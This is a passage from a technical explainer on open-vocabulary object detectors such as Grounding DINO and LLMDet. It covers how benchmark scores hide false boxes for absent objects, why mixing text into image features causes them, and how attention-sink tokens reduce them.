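| Grounding DINO, large | open | 52.5 | 62.6 |
| DINO, small | closed | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| Grounding DINO, small | open | 46.7 | 56.9 |

The ten-point gap between Grounding DINO's zero-shot score of 52.5 and DINO's 62.5 comes from training on COCO, not from the open vocabulary. Grounding DINO reaches 62.6 once it has also trained on COCO. The small versions of the two models are easier to compare because they share an image encoder and both trained only on Objects365, another detection dataset, before COCO. They score almost the same before training on COCO and exactly the same after it.

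The researchers could give DINO a zero-shot score on COCO, despite its closed vocabulary, because Objects365 has classes for nearly everything on COCO's list and they could translate DINO's outputs into COCO's classes. "Zero-shot" here means that the images are new, though the model has already trained on most of the object classes. When a model gains ten points from training on COCO, it is thus mostly learning how COCO's photographs look and how its annotators draw and name boxes.

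Fine-tuning helps more when the classes are less familiar. On LVIS, it raised the small Grounding DINO's AP from 25.6 to 52.1 overall, and from 14.4 to 35.4 on the rare classes. In the forest images, Kim and colleagues could search for hats with the original Grounding DINO without further training, but its AP for hats was 0.8, compared with 53.3 after fine-tuning on labelled hats. Average recall for hats hardly changed, from 85.4% to 85.7%. The original model already drew boxes around the hats, but it gave so many other boxes higher scores for "hat" that the correct ones were almost useless.

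Zero-shot scores on COCO have risen little since 2023, when the small Grounding DINO reached 48.4 with its largest training set. *SL-Ground* (2026) reported 48.8, *HDINO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 49.2 for its small model, and *VL-DINO* (2026) reported 48.5 and 50.0 for its two sizes. Efficiency has improved more visibly, with HDINO needing 2.2 million training images compared with 5.4 million for Grounding DINO.

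Training on COCO still makes a large difference. It raises the small HDINO from 49.2 to 56.4, and the detector in *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) from 45.8 to 55.9, above the closed-vocabulary YOLOv11 in the same comparison. The largest LLMDet scores 59.0 when prompted with all 80 names, but this is not a zero-shot result because its training data include COCO.

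*YOLO-World* (Cheng, 2024) gives 66.0 as the best COCO score for traditional, closed-vocabulary detectors, a few points above any open-vocabulary score mentioned here. That figure does not come from a matched pair like the two versions of DINO, so it is little evidence of how much an open vocabulary reduces accuracy. It is still a good reason to choose a closed-vocabulary detector for COCO's 80 classes.

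### Someone has to supply the name

An open-vocabulary detector still searches only for the objects named in its prompt, although the user can change the prompt at any time. This limit matters a great deal for a car that has to avoid whatever is lying on the road, but not for someone who only wants to find tractors.

One way around it is to use a generic name. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried five such prompts on 179 street photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small obstacles such as toys on the road. Each photograph had one labelled object. These are the results for Grounding DINO at a low threshold of 0.1, with a closed-vocabulary Faster R-CNN trained on COCO for comparison:

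| Detector and prompt | Objects found | Objects missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 154 | 25 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO, "object . animal . person" | 167 | 12 | 2,540 |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 162 | 17 | 2,033 |
| Grounding DINO, "obstacle on the street" | 118 | 61 | 1,562 |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 100 | 79 | 2,400 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37 | 142 | 680 |

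Given the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO missed fewer than one object in ten, while Faster R-CNN missed about four in five. But Grounding DINO also drew around 11 false boxes per photograph. Some of these may fit the prompt. A parked car, for example, is also an object on the street, but a box around it would count as false because the car was not the labelled object. A driving system would still have to work out which of the dozen or so boxes contained the toy.

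The prompt "something on the street" led to more than four times as many misses as "object on the street", though the two mean nearly the same to a person. YOLO-World was even more sensitive to wording, finding 22 of the 179 objects with "object" and 133 with "object on the street".

Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to add unusual objects to the same scenes. With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO missed 934 of the 3,539 objects, or 26%, compared with 38% for Faster R-CNN. An object's location seemed to matter more than its type. When the researchers placed a robot at many points on the same road, the misses clustered in certain areas, which differed from scene to scene. Some generated objects looked unrealistic, so the exact rates may not apply to real obstacles. This is less likely to explain the clusters, which appeared even when the type of object stayed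 the same.

A generic prompt also produces a generic label, because the label on the box is the prompt itself. The label "object on the street" identifies the object no better than an open-world detector's "unknown" label.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes two alternatives to typing a name. In visual prompting, the user supplies an example picture of the object, which helps when the name is unclear but not when nobody knows what to look for. In prompt-free detection, a language model can write a name for each region.

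A related approach uses one model to list what is in the image and passes the list to an ordinary open-vocabulary detector. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used an image-describing model to name the objects in COCO photographs, removed words that were not nouns with the dictionary database WordNet, and gave the rest to Grounding DINO. To score the results, they used a language model to translate the names into COCO's classes. The AP was 40.5, compared with 55.7 when Grounding DINO received COCO's own list. Liu and colleagues report only 48.4 for a model of this size without COCO training, so this version was probably trained on COCO images. Both the 40.5 and the 55.7 may therefore be lower on unfamiliar photographs.

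If the first model overlooks an object, the object's name never reaches the detector. The first model can also name objects that are absent, because its instructions were to list both visible objects and others that "might normally appear in similar contexts". For a photograph of a farmyard, the prompt could easily include "tractor" when there is no tractor. The longer list may cover objects that the first model missed, but the detector then has to reject the names that do not apply.

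Names chosen by a first model can also improve detection when the detector isn't allowed to report them. In their test with eight classes, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, which measures how well a text fits an image, to choose eight of the 1,203 LVIS names for each photograph. They removed names too closely related to the requested classes, added the rest to the prompt, and allowed the detector to report only the requested classes. This raised the AP of the large Grounding DINO from 44.3 to 52.2 and added about 40 milliseconds to a detection that took just over half a second. When the prompt already contained all 80 COCO names, the same procedure lowered AP from 52.6 to 50.7.

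## How often open-vocabulary detectors report objects that are absent

Researchers have measured how often open-vocabulary detectors report absent objects by prompting them for things that are not in a photograph and counting the boxes they draw. In some of these tests, the detectors drew more than one false box per photograph. The rate matters because a detector that labelled a golden retriever "tractor" once in a thousand photographs would still be useful for finding tractors, but not if it made that mistake in most photographs.

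### What counts as a background false positive

A background false positive is a box on an image that contains none of the prompted objects. The box may well frame a real object. For example, Ruis and colleagues show LLMDet labelling skis "parakeet".

A misplaced box is a less serious error than a box for an absent object. If the prompt is "dog" and the box covers only the dog's head, the overlap may be too small for the box to count as correct, but the user still learns that the photograph contains a dog.

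Confusions between similar things are harder to classify. Ruis and colleagues also mention a Labrador detected as a Cocker Spaniel and an ordinary pumpkin detected as a jack-o'-lantern. If the photograph contains no Cocker Spaniel, the first is a background false positive by the definition above, and their counts include such cases. But unlike mistaking a dog for a tractor, this is an error people also make.

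A detector can also find the right kind of object but get its description wrong. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues) tests this with the FG-OVD benchmark, which gives each object one correct description and up to ten wrong ones that differ in colour, material, pattern or transparency. For a lamp with a white plastic shade, one of the hardest wrong descriptions changed only the plastic to velvet. Most of the detectors struggled to pick the correct description. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar benchmark, OVDEval, which also covers positions, relationships and negations such as kitchen staff not wearing gloves.

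Ordinary AP penalises these errors too little. Suppose an image contains a red car and a blue car, and a detector that ignores colour puts both labels on both cars. Yao and colleagues calculate an AP of 50 for each label, because the detector finds every car but half of its boxes are wrong. AP is 50 when the wrong car scores higher. If the right car scores higher, the wrong box ranks last and AP is 100, so a detector that guessed colours at random would average 75.

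Both groups of researchers deal with this by keeping only the highest-scoring box at each location before they compute AP. This works because a box with the correct label can outscore one with the wrong label. When a user prompts for "tractor" alone, there is no correctly labeled box to outscore the false one on the dog, so the false box stays in the results.

### Why COCO and LVIS scores hide the problem

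Almost every image in COCO and LVIS contains at least one labelled object. In the usual COCO test, the detector receives all 80 class names at once, so the prompt nearly always names something in the picture. Ruis and colleagues found that the false tractor usually disappears when the prompt also names something present, such as "grass". The standard test therefore rarely creates the conditions in which the error occurs. Those conditions are common in many real uses, since a security camera records mostly empty scenes and most medical images don't show the disease a doctor is looking for.

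Some tests hide even more false positives because researchers prompt the detector with only the classes that each image contains. In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in 3D detection, where a model estimates an object's position and size in space from a single photograph. They scored the same predictions twice, once with all boxes and once without the boxes for classes absent from the image.

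Removing those boxes raised AP by between 8% and 117%, depending on the model and dataset. On ScanNet-200, a set of indoor scenes with 196 classes, the AP of the model OVMono3D rose from 2.44 to 5.29. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the gain varied widely by class. The AP of another model, DetAny3D, rose from 26.7 to 37.4 for trucks but only from 42.0 to 42.1 for cars. DetAny3D had labelled many cars as trucks, and removing the boxes for absent classes eliminated these errors from every image without a truck.

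Both models get their initial boxes from Grounding DINO. Most of these errors are confusions between classes in a long prompt, so they don't show what happens when the user types one name. But they show how much a score can depend on whether the test lets the detector report absent objects. Gladkova and colleagues point out that a detector in real use has no list of what each image contains.

### Boxes for "lorem ipsum"

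Users noticed the problem before researchers measured it. Ruis and colleagues cite a 2023 discussion on Grounding DINO's GitHub page titled "Many false positives". *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) tested Grounding DINO with phrases that matched nothing in the image, such as "blue mask" and "straight edge". The images included brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of diseased coffee leaves. Even "lorem ipsum", which is meaningless filler text, produced several boxes on a coffee leaf.

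They used low thresholds, from 0.16 to 0.3, which let in more false boxes than higher thresholds would. However, boxes for phrases that matched nothing often scored higher than correct boxes for phrases that did match. In those cases, raising the threshold would remove the correct boxes first.

Mumuni and Mumuni also noticed that the false boxes were usually large, often enclosing the whole image, while the target objects were small. They therefore rejected every box that covered more than a chosen share of the image. To measure the effect, they passed the remaining boxes to a second model that outlines objects, and compared its outlines with hand-drawn ones on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect). For one coffee disease, rejecting boxes larger than 12% of the image raised the score from 0.08 to 0.94. For lungs in chest X-rays, which fill much more of the image, the score rose only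 from 0.54 to 0.71.

The rule requires knowing in advance how big the object will look, so it would not help much with tractors, which can be tiny or fill the whole photograph. The study also relies on examples and plots, so it doesn't give the share of images on which Grounding DINO draws false boxes.

### Counting false boxes on LVIS

Ruis and colleagues counted detections of absent objects in 2026. For each LVIS image, they prompted the detector with one class at a time, using the labelled classes and those that annotators had confirmed absent. Any box for an absent class is an error, regardless of its location.

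They call the average number of such boxes per absent-class prompt the false-positive rate. The name is slightly misleading because this average can exceed 1, unlike a false-positive rate in the usual sense. The medium-sized LLMDet had a rate of 2.4 at a threshold of 0.25. At that rate, a user who checked one photograph for 100 absent objects, one at a time, would get about 240 false boxes on average. The number of prompts that produced at least one box can't be inferred from this rate, since a few prompts with very many boxes could raise it.

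A higher threshold removes correct boxes as well as false ones. To measure this loss, the researchers raised each detector's threshold until the rate of false boxes fell to a chosen value, then discarded all boxes below that threshold and recomputed AP for the classes that were present. At a threshold of 0.25, the medium LLMDet produces about 2,400 false boxes for 1,000 absent-class prompts. Reaching a rate of 0.05 requires raising the threshold until only 50 remain.

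This procedure gives every detector its own threshold, so it is fair to models whose scores run on different scales. These are the results, with AP as a percentage:

| Detector | Design | AP with no limit | AP at rate 0.25 | AP at rate 0.05 | AP at rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmDet-Turbo | early fusion | 22.8 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| GLIP, small | early fusion | 33.3 | 25.7 | 18.0 | 11.6 |
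| Grounding DINO, small | early fusion | 39.6 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| MM-Grounding DINO, small | early fusion | 40.7 | 25.7 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| LLMDet, small | early fusion | 46.4 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| LLMDet, medium | early fusion | 46.6 | 21.8 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| LLMDet, large | early fusion | 48.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 | 11.3 |
| YOLO-World, large | late interaction | 24.5 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| OV-DINO, small | late interaction | 34.9 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 27.4 |

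Grounding DINO loses three quarters of its AP when limited to one false box per 20 prompts, and over 90% when limited to one per 100. OV-DINO loses about a tenth of its AP at the first limit and a fifth at the second. With no limit on false boxes, the large LLMDet is 14 points ahead of OV-DINO, but at one per 20 prompts it is 10 points behind. Someone choosing between these two by published AP would therefore pick the wrong one for a task in which most images are empty.

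Even a rate of 0.01 may be too high for some uses. A camera that takes one picture a minute and checks each for an intruder would produce about 14 false alarms a day at that rate, and 72 at 0.05.

The test is deliberately hard on early-fusion detectors, because the prompt names only one object and that object is absent. But people do use such prompts, for example to check whether a photograph contains a tractor. Adding more names helps only if one of them matches something in the image. When Ruis and colleagues added more absent classes, the false boxes remained.

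### Common classes and familiar images

Everyday words, which occur often in training data, did not produce fewer of these errors in a test by Ruis and colleagues. They compared the 57 LVIS classes that also belong to COCO with the remaining 1,146, most of which are less common. Both groups averaged 2.3 false boxes per class and image.

The content of the photograph affected the number of false boxes more than the word did. Images with more medium-sized and large objects tended to produce more false boxes, but the correlation was moderate (0.34) and accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The true correlation may be stronger, since LVIS leaves many large objects unlabelled. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the detector draws boxes around whatever objects it finds and then gives them the only name available.

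They repeated the AP measurement on POPE, a benchmark that other researchers had built to test whether models that answer questions about images invent objects. It takes its images and labels from COCO and asks about one object at a time, so it was easy to turn into a detection test:

| Detector | AP with no limit | AP at rate 0.05 | AP at rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP, small | 50.7 | 30.2 | 9.2 |
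| Grounding DINO, small | 54.6 | 41.3 | 29.3 |
| MM-Grounding DINO, small | 55.2 | 26.2 | 10.7 |
| LLMDet, small | 59.0 | 27.8 | 17.7 |

Grounding DINO keeps 76% of its AP at a rate of 0.05 on COCO, compared with 25% on LVIS, even though LVIS also uses COCO's images. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's training, which included COCO. They argue that the model learned to give sensible scores for COCO's combination of images and classes, without learning to reject absent objects in general.

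This is plausible, but POPE also seems to be an easier test. The other three detectors keep 47% to 60% of their AP at a rate of 0.05, and all three keep less on LVIS. Training on COCO can therefore explain only part of Grounding DINO's improvement. A low false-positive rate on familiar classes and images may not carry over to others.

### False alarms in a search for missing people

Kim and colleagues tested four detectors on the task of finding a missing person in a forest by drone, where each false detection may send rescuers to the wrong place. The researchers used 4,400 forest images without people. They had placed belongings such as jackets, hats and bags in 4,220 of them, and the other 180 contained no belongings.

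They used two prompts, "person" alone and a list of six names that added clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors produced these false "person" boxes:

| Detector | Images with a false "person", six names | False boxes, six names | False boxes, "person" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 100% | 91,457 | 89,942 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 43% | 2,642 | 3,686 |
| Grounding DINO | 27% | 1,467 | 3,977 |
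| OWLv2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GLIP drew about 21 false boxes per image, most of them on bare forest. It was still the worst of the four at a threshold of 0.5. Adding the names of the belongings cut Grounding DINO's false boxes by more than half, probably because a jacket on the ground could now get the label "clothes".

With the prompt "person", 74% of Grounding DINO's false boxes overlapped a labelled belonging, so it was often mistaking a jacket or a bag for a person. This is closer to confusing related things than to reporting a tractor where there is a dog, and a rescue team might want to see the jacket. But another 818 false boxes touched no labelled object, about one for every five images. In a real search, where nearly every picture shows only trees and undergrowth, most errors would probably be of this kind.

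Whether fine-tuning on forest images reduced false alarms depended on the prompt. The researchers always used the list of six names during this training. After fine-tuning, Grounding DINO's false boxes with the same list fell from 1,467 to about 300, but with "person" alone they rose from 3,977 to about 5,200. An operator who then shortened the prompt from the list to "person" would get about 17 times as many false alarms from the same images.

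### What OWLv2's zero costs

OWLv2 drew no false boxes in 4,400 images, and its AP for "person" was 58.0, slightly higher than the other three. But the researchers computed AP with no minimum score, so it doesn't measure how many people OWLv2 finds at a threshold of 0.25. These results therefore don't establish that OWLv2 is the best choice for the search.

Results at a higher threshold suggest that the detector may miss many people. At 0.5, the original OWLv2 found none of the 20,895 labelled people in the test images. Its lack of false alarms at that setting is therefore uninformative, because a detector that never reports anything also has none. At 0.25 it found some people, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many.

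Other work confirms that OWLv2 and its predecessor OWL-ViT often give correct boxes low scores. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, studied how detections change when a user rewords the prompt. In one of their examples, OWL-ViT correctly boxed a person at a food truck with a score of 0.20 for "person" and 0.09 for "human", so a threshold of 0.25 would have removed the box under both wordings. In another, OWLv2's box on a real dining table passed a threshold of 0.10 with only one of three wordings.

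A lower threshold would find more people but might also produce false alarms. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all find the same share of the people, then count the false boxes. Another option is to fix the false-positive rate and compare the remaining performance, as Ruis and colleagues did on LVIS. Their results for YOLO-World and OV-DINO suggest that some detectors can avoid most false boxes without losing much performance, but they don't show whether OWLv2 could do the same in a forest.

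Fine-tuning raised OWLv2's scores, so it could then find people at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.25, it drew about 216 false boxes, or one per 20 images. That is still far fewer than the 5,200 that the fine-tuned Grounding DINO drew with the prompt "person", and changing the prompt did not change the number.

Thakur and Singhal also measured OWL-ViT's false boxes at a lower threshold of 0.10. They prompted the detector for absent classes in 100 COCO images, using several wordings for each class. It returned at least one box for 649 of 17,947 prompts, or 3.6%. By Ruis and colleagues' measure, the rate was 0.07 false boxes per prompt. In 176 of 2,799 combinations of an image and an absent class, some wordings produced a box and others did not.

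In a larger test, they compared OWL-ViT with the small Grounding DINO on 30 COCO classes, using AP50 and one standard name per class. When they prompted only for classes present in the image, Grounding DINO scored 83.3 and OWL-ViT 62.3. When they also prompted for absent classes, Grounding DINO fell to 59.0 and OWL-ViT to 50.1. Any detector would lose some AP this way, because every extra prompt is another chance to make a mistake. Grounding DINO lost about twice as many points as OWL-ViT but remained ahead. So a detector that draws more false boxes can still be better overall if it is much better at finding the objects that are present.

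### Closed-vocabulary detectors make these errors too

A closed-vocabulary detector can also report one of its classes in an image that contains none. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, collected 3,772 photographs without any COCO objects and added them to COCO's 5,000 validation images. The new photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that mostly show one main object each. They chose 50 kinds of object, including the dugong, a sea mammal that detectors often label "bear".

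If a detector ignored the new photographs, its AP would stay the same. Instead, every detector lost points:

| Detector | Vocabulary | AP on COCO | AP with the added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | closed | 43.2 | 41.2 |
| RT-DETR | closed | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv9-E | closed | 55.6 | 50.2 |
| DINO, large | closed | 58.4 | 56.3 |
| Co-DETR | closed | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| YOLO-World, not trained on COCO | open | 46.8 | 43.0 |
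| Grounding DINO, small, not trained on COCO | open | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Grounding DINO, medium, trained on COCO | open | 56.9 | 54.5 |

Some closed-vocabulary detectors lost more AP than Grounding DINO, and their false boxes often had high confidence scores. When Liu and colleagues removed every YOLOv9-E box that scored above 0.3 on the added photographs, the detector's AP recovered from 50.2 to 54.5, so most of the loss came from those boxes.

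These results do not show that the two kinds of detector make such errors equally often. The researchers chose the photographs because Co-DETR, a closed-vocabulary detector, had drawn a box on them with a score above 0.3. It would have drawn false boxes less often on a random sample of photographs without COCO objects. The open-vocabulary detectors also received all 80 names in one prompt. An image with one false box then counts against one class, whereas the method of Ruis and colleagues gives each absent name a separate chance to produce false boxes.

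At a threshold of 0.25, the YOLO model trained on driving scenes drew 701 wrong boxes on 1,000 images, or about 0.7 per image, for its whole list of classes. Researchers had picked those images because they resembled the model's classes. At the same threshold, the medium LLMDet drew 2.4 boxes per image on ordinary photographs for a single absent name. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but the choice of images should have favoured LLMDet.

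Users of an open-vocabulary detector, unlike users of a closed one, might reduce false positives by adding the name of the object that confuses it to the prompt. Liu and colleagues added the names of the 50 objects in the new photographs, such as "dugong", to the 80 COCO names. With the longer prompt, the added photographs lowered the small Grounding DINO's AP by 0.9 points, compared with 3.9 before. But the longer prompt also lowered its AP on the ordinary COCO images from 48.5 to 45.4, so its final score was no better. For the medium version, the loss from the added photographs barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.0 points. The researchers warn that Grounding DINO can behave abnormally with these extra names, so the small version's improvement may not be reliable.

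## Why mixing text into the image features produces false positives

Detectors such as Grounding DINO and LLMDet use attention layers to blend text into their image features. Ruis and colleagues argue that these layers cause the false tractor, in four steps:

1. An attention layer gives each image vector a weighted blend of the text vectors. The weights add up to 1, so the layer cannot ignore every name at once.
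2. If the prompt names only absent things, every image vector takes in some of those names.
3. The detector proposes boxes on anything that looks like an object, including the dog. The features for that box now contain traces of "tractor".
4. The scoring step compares these features with the text vector for "tractor", finds a match and gives the box a high score.

### A worked example

For each image vector, an attention layer computes one logit per text token, which measures how well the token matches the vector. It turns the logits into weights the same way Faster R-CNN computes class probabilities, by dividing each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

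Suppose an image vector on the dog's back has a logit of −3 for "tractor", which is a poor match. If "tractor" is the only token, its weight is exp(−3)/exp(−3) = 1, and it would still be 1 if the logit were −30. Now add a neutral token with a logit of 0. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05 and exp(0) is 1, the weight on "tractor" falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. With eight neutral tokens, it falls to about 0.006.

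The three-number vectors used earlier show what this does to the score. The dog's vector was (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "tractor" was (−1, 0.5, 2), which gave a dot product of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. Suppose the layer multiplies the "tractor" vector by its weight and adds it to the dog's vector, and that neutral tokens add nothing:

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight on "tractor" | Dot product with "tractor" | Score |
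|---|---|---|---|
| no mixing | 0 | −1.50 | 0.18 |
| "tractor" | 1 | 3.75 | 0.98 |
| "tractor" and one neutral token | 0.05 | −1.25 | 0.22 |
| "tractor" and eight neutral tokens | 0.006 | −1.47 | 0.19 |

The score jumps to 0.98 because the detector is now partly comparing the word "tractor" with itself. The numbers are only illustrative, since a real detector has several layers that transform the vectors before blending them.

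### Evidence from attention and from the prompt

Ruis and colleagues mapped the attention in LLMDet's first fusion layer for a photograph of a golden retriever. With the prompt "tractor", almost all of the image vectors attended to the word, including those covering the dog. This matches what the explanation predicts, but the result comes from only one layer of one model, tested on one photograph.

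Adding more absent names to the prompt does not remove the false boxes, which agrees with the arithmetic. If "tractor", "canoe" and "piano" all have a logit of −3, each gets a third of the weight, and the only text mixed into the image vectors still comes from absent names.

Adding the name of something present, such as "grass", usually removes the false tractor. The image vectors on the lawn match "grass" well, so the effect is easy to explain there, but the false box is on the dog, which matches neither name. If the dog's logits are −2 for "grass" and −3 for "tractor", the weight on "tractor" is still 0.27. In the worked example, that would give a score of 0.48, well above a threshold of 0.25.

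The attention weights alone therefore don't explain why "grass" helps. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a later part of the network sets its confidence by comparing how strongly each name shows up in the image features. A clear match for "grass" would then lower the score for "tractor". They connect this to training, where nearly every image contains something named in the prompt. Popular training software discards images without boxes by default. The network only has to learn to keep the traces of absent names weaker than those of present ones, and it gets almost no training on prompts where every name is absent. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

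An experiment with pasted pictures fits the same idea. The researchers pasted a small picture of a tractor next to the dog, ran the detector with the prompt "tractor", and ignored any box on the pasted picture. The false box on the dog disappeared. The method worked well for prominent objects but not for small or barely visible ones, and it needs an example picture for every name.

The correlation of 0.34 between false boxes and the number of medium and large objects is weaker evidence. More objects give the detector more places to attach the wrong name, but a detector that made mistakes for another reason would probably also make more of them in a crowded picture.

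The researchers also intervened directly in the attention layers. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. Disabling or damping the heads that responded most to absent names improved the results somewhat but also harmed correct detections. These heads seem to contribute to both the false boxes and the correct ones.

### Attention sinks

As a remedy, Ruis and colleagues propose adding neutral tokens, which they call attention sinks, to the prompt. The detector processes these like ordinary class names, so an image vector that matches none of the real names can take in mostly sink tokens. The detector then scores each box against both the sinks and the names, and the program discards any box whose best label is a sink. This takes a few lines of code and no training. *Fantastic Tractor Dogs and how not to find them* (Burghouts, 2026), a short summary by one of the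 researchers, compares the sinks to drains for misplaced attention.

These are the results on LVIS, at a limit of one false box per 100 prompts and with no limit:

| Detector | AP at rate 0.01, original | AP at rate 0.01, with sinks | AP with no limit, original | AP with no limit, with sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP, small | 11.6 | 16.6 | 33.3 | 30.2 |
| Grounding DINO, small | 3.7 | 7.3 | 39.6 | 35.9 |
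| MM-Grounding DINO, small | 7.6 | 21.4 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| LLMDet, small | 4.5 | 22.3 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| LLMDet, medium | 4.7 | 22.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| LLMDet, large | 11.3 | 18.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 |

The small LLMDet improves fivefold at the strict limit. Grounding DINO's AP doubles but only reaches 7.3, so sinks are far from a full solution for that model. None of the six reaches the 27.4 of OV-DINO, the best late-interaction detector in the comparison. At the looser limit of one false box per 20 prompts, the three LLMDet models score 31.8 to 34.9 with sinks, about level with OV-DINO's 31.6.

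Sinks lower ordinary AP for three of the detectors, by up to 3.7 points, and raise it for the other three. With sinks, the small LLMDet lost 7.1 points on POPE, the test based on COCO images. The losses come mostly from real objects with low scores, such as a bicycle that LLMDet found without sinks but missed with them.

A sink has to match image vectors better than an absent name does, but not so well that it competes with a correct one. In the worked example, eight neutral tokens leave a weight of 0.72 for a name with a logit of 3, while 24 leave only 0.46. But in real detectors, using more than the best number of sinks never harmed detection. For the small LLMDet, 24 sinks worked best, although most of the gain came from the first eight.

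The best kind of sink depends on the model. Random vectors worked best for the original Grounding DINO, and the average of all word vectors in the vocabulary worked best for GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO. Neither worked well for LLMDet, which needed a string of brackets and parentheses. The researchers could choose between candidates using 64 labelled images from Pascal VOC, because results there predicted results on LVIS. Sinks trained on Pascal VOC did no better than untrained ones.

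Sinks are also a useful test of the explanation. They leave the network's weights and training data unchanged, so neither can account for the improvement. However, they change what the image vectors take in and also compete with the real names for each box. That competition could remove false boxes even if attention didn't cause them.

*The Cost of Omission*, the November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, helps to separate the two effects. The researchers let 24 sinks pass through the whole network but did not allow them to win a box at the end. They prompted each detector for one absent class in each of 5,000 COCO images and counted the images with at least one false box scoring above 0.05. They also tested the method described earlier, in which CLIP proposes names for other things in the image that the detector may not report:

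| Detector | Original | With sinks | With proposed names | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, large | 94% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Grounding DINO, small | 95% | 26% | 50% | 23% |
| LLMDet, large | 97% | 78% | 31% | 25% |
| GLIP, small | 100% | 99% | 94% | 83% |

The original detectors do so badly partly because the threshold is very low. For Grounding DINO, the sinks removed most of the errors without competing for boxes, so they must have changed the scores from inside the network. This is good evidence that the names of absent objects enter the image features when text is mixed in.

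The sinks helped LLMDet much less, but Zhang and colleagues used average word vectors for every model, which Ruis and colleagues had found unsuitable for LLMDet. GLIP's result is hard to interpret because the measure counts an image with one false box the same as an image with 50.

The results with the proposed names confirm the "grass" finding on a much larger scale. The large Grounding DINO made errors on 94% of images without the proposed names and on 10% with them, even though it could not use the names as labels.

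### Why the choice of extra names matters

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied a related error, in which the detector gives an unnamed object one of the names in the prompt, as when Grounding DINO labelled the vase "bowl". With eight names in the prompt, the large Grounding DINO misnamed 52% of the labelled objects whose names were missing from the prompt. Sinks reduced the share to 25%, proposed names reduced it to 11%, and using both reduced it to 7%.

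Adding the names of present objects recovered 12.43 points of AP50, while adding the names of absent objects recovered only the 0.65 points mentioned earlier. This suggests that an extra name doesn't help merely by drawing attention away from the wrong name.

To find where in the network a name has its effect, the researchers removed an object's own name from one stage at a time. They left the final scoring step unchanged and did not allow the object's own name as a label. As a control, they removed from the same stage the name of an object that was not in the image. Across 587 objects, removing the object's own name from the decoder, which refines the boxes, made a wrong label 15.8 percentage points more likely than the control did. The difference was 1.2 points for the feature enhancer and 0.5 points for candidate selection, and neither was clearly different from zero.

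In GLIP, nearly all the effect came from the last three of its six fusion layers, although attention to the object's name peaked earlier. A map of the first fusion layer, like the one for the golden retriever, may therefore show a stage that matters little to the final label. But these experiments concern objects that the prompt doesn't name, and a prompt that names only objects absent from the image could affect the network at a different stage.

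A short calculation shows why the amount of attention is not enough to predict the effect of a name. Let $A$ be the blend of text that a candidate box takes in from the original prompt. If extra tokens receive a share $m$ of the attention and their own blend is $\bar{A}_P$, the new blend is

$$A_{\text{new}} = (1-m)A + m\bar{A}_P$$

The change is therefore $m(\bar{A}_P - A)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score for "bowl", which shows how the score responds to small changes in the blend. The score then changes by approximately

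$$m\,(g \cdot \bar{A}_P - g \cdot A)$$

Suppose the original blend contributes 2 to the raw score for "bowl" on a candidate that frames a vase, and an extra token then takes half of the attention. If the token is a sink that contributes 0, the score changes by 0.5 × (0 − 2), or −1. If it is the word "vase" and contributes −1, the score changes by −1.5. A token that contributes 3 would raise the wrong score by 0.5. The changes differ because the tokens' vectors point in different directions, even though each token receives the same attention.

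Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing each object's name and measuring how much the score of a competing label changed. For the large Grounding DINO, the predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured changes, compared with 0.71 for the share of attention on the name. For the large LLMDet, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.52. The prediction should do better because it uses the score's own gradient, but the size of the gap shows how much an attention map leaves out.

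This also explains why sinks cannot fully replace a missing name. Adding 24 sinks to the decoder's text attention left 94% of the effect of removing an object's own name.

Adding names that correctly describe the image can still make the detector miss an object. When the prompt was "train", adding "bullet train" and "railcar" suppressed a correct detection of a train, and removing them restored it. The method therefore filters out closely related names.

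Extra names can also have opposite effects within the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model that writes its boxes as text, using F1, which combines precision and recall. With eight names listed before the image, F1 was 37.5. With all 80 names it fell to 28.3, although the model could still report only the same eight. The researchers then combined the image features from the short list with the full list at the answering stage, and F1 fell further, to 25.8. The longer list therefore raised F1 by 2.5 points through its effect on the image features but lowered it by 11.7 points through its effect on the answering stage.

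### Several names on a construction site

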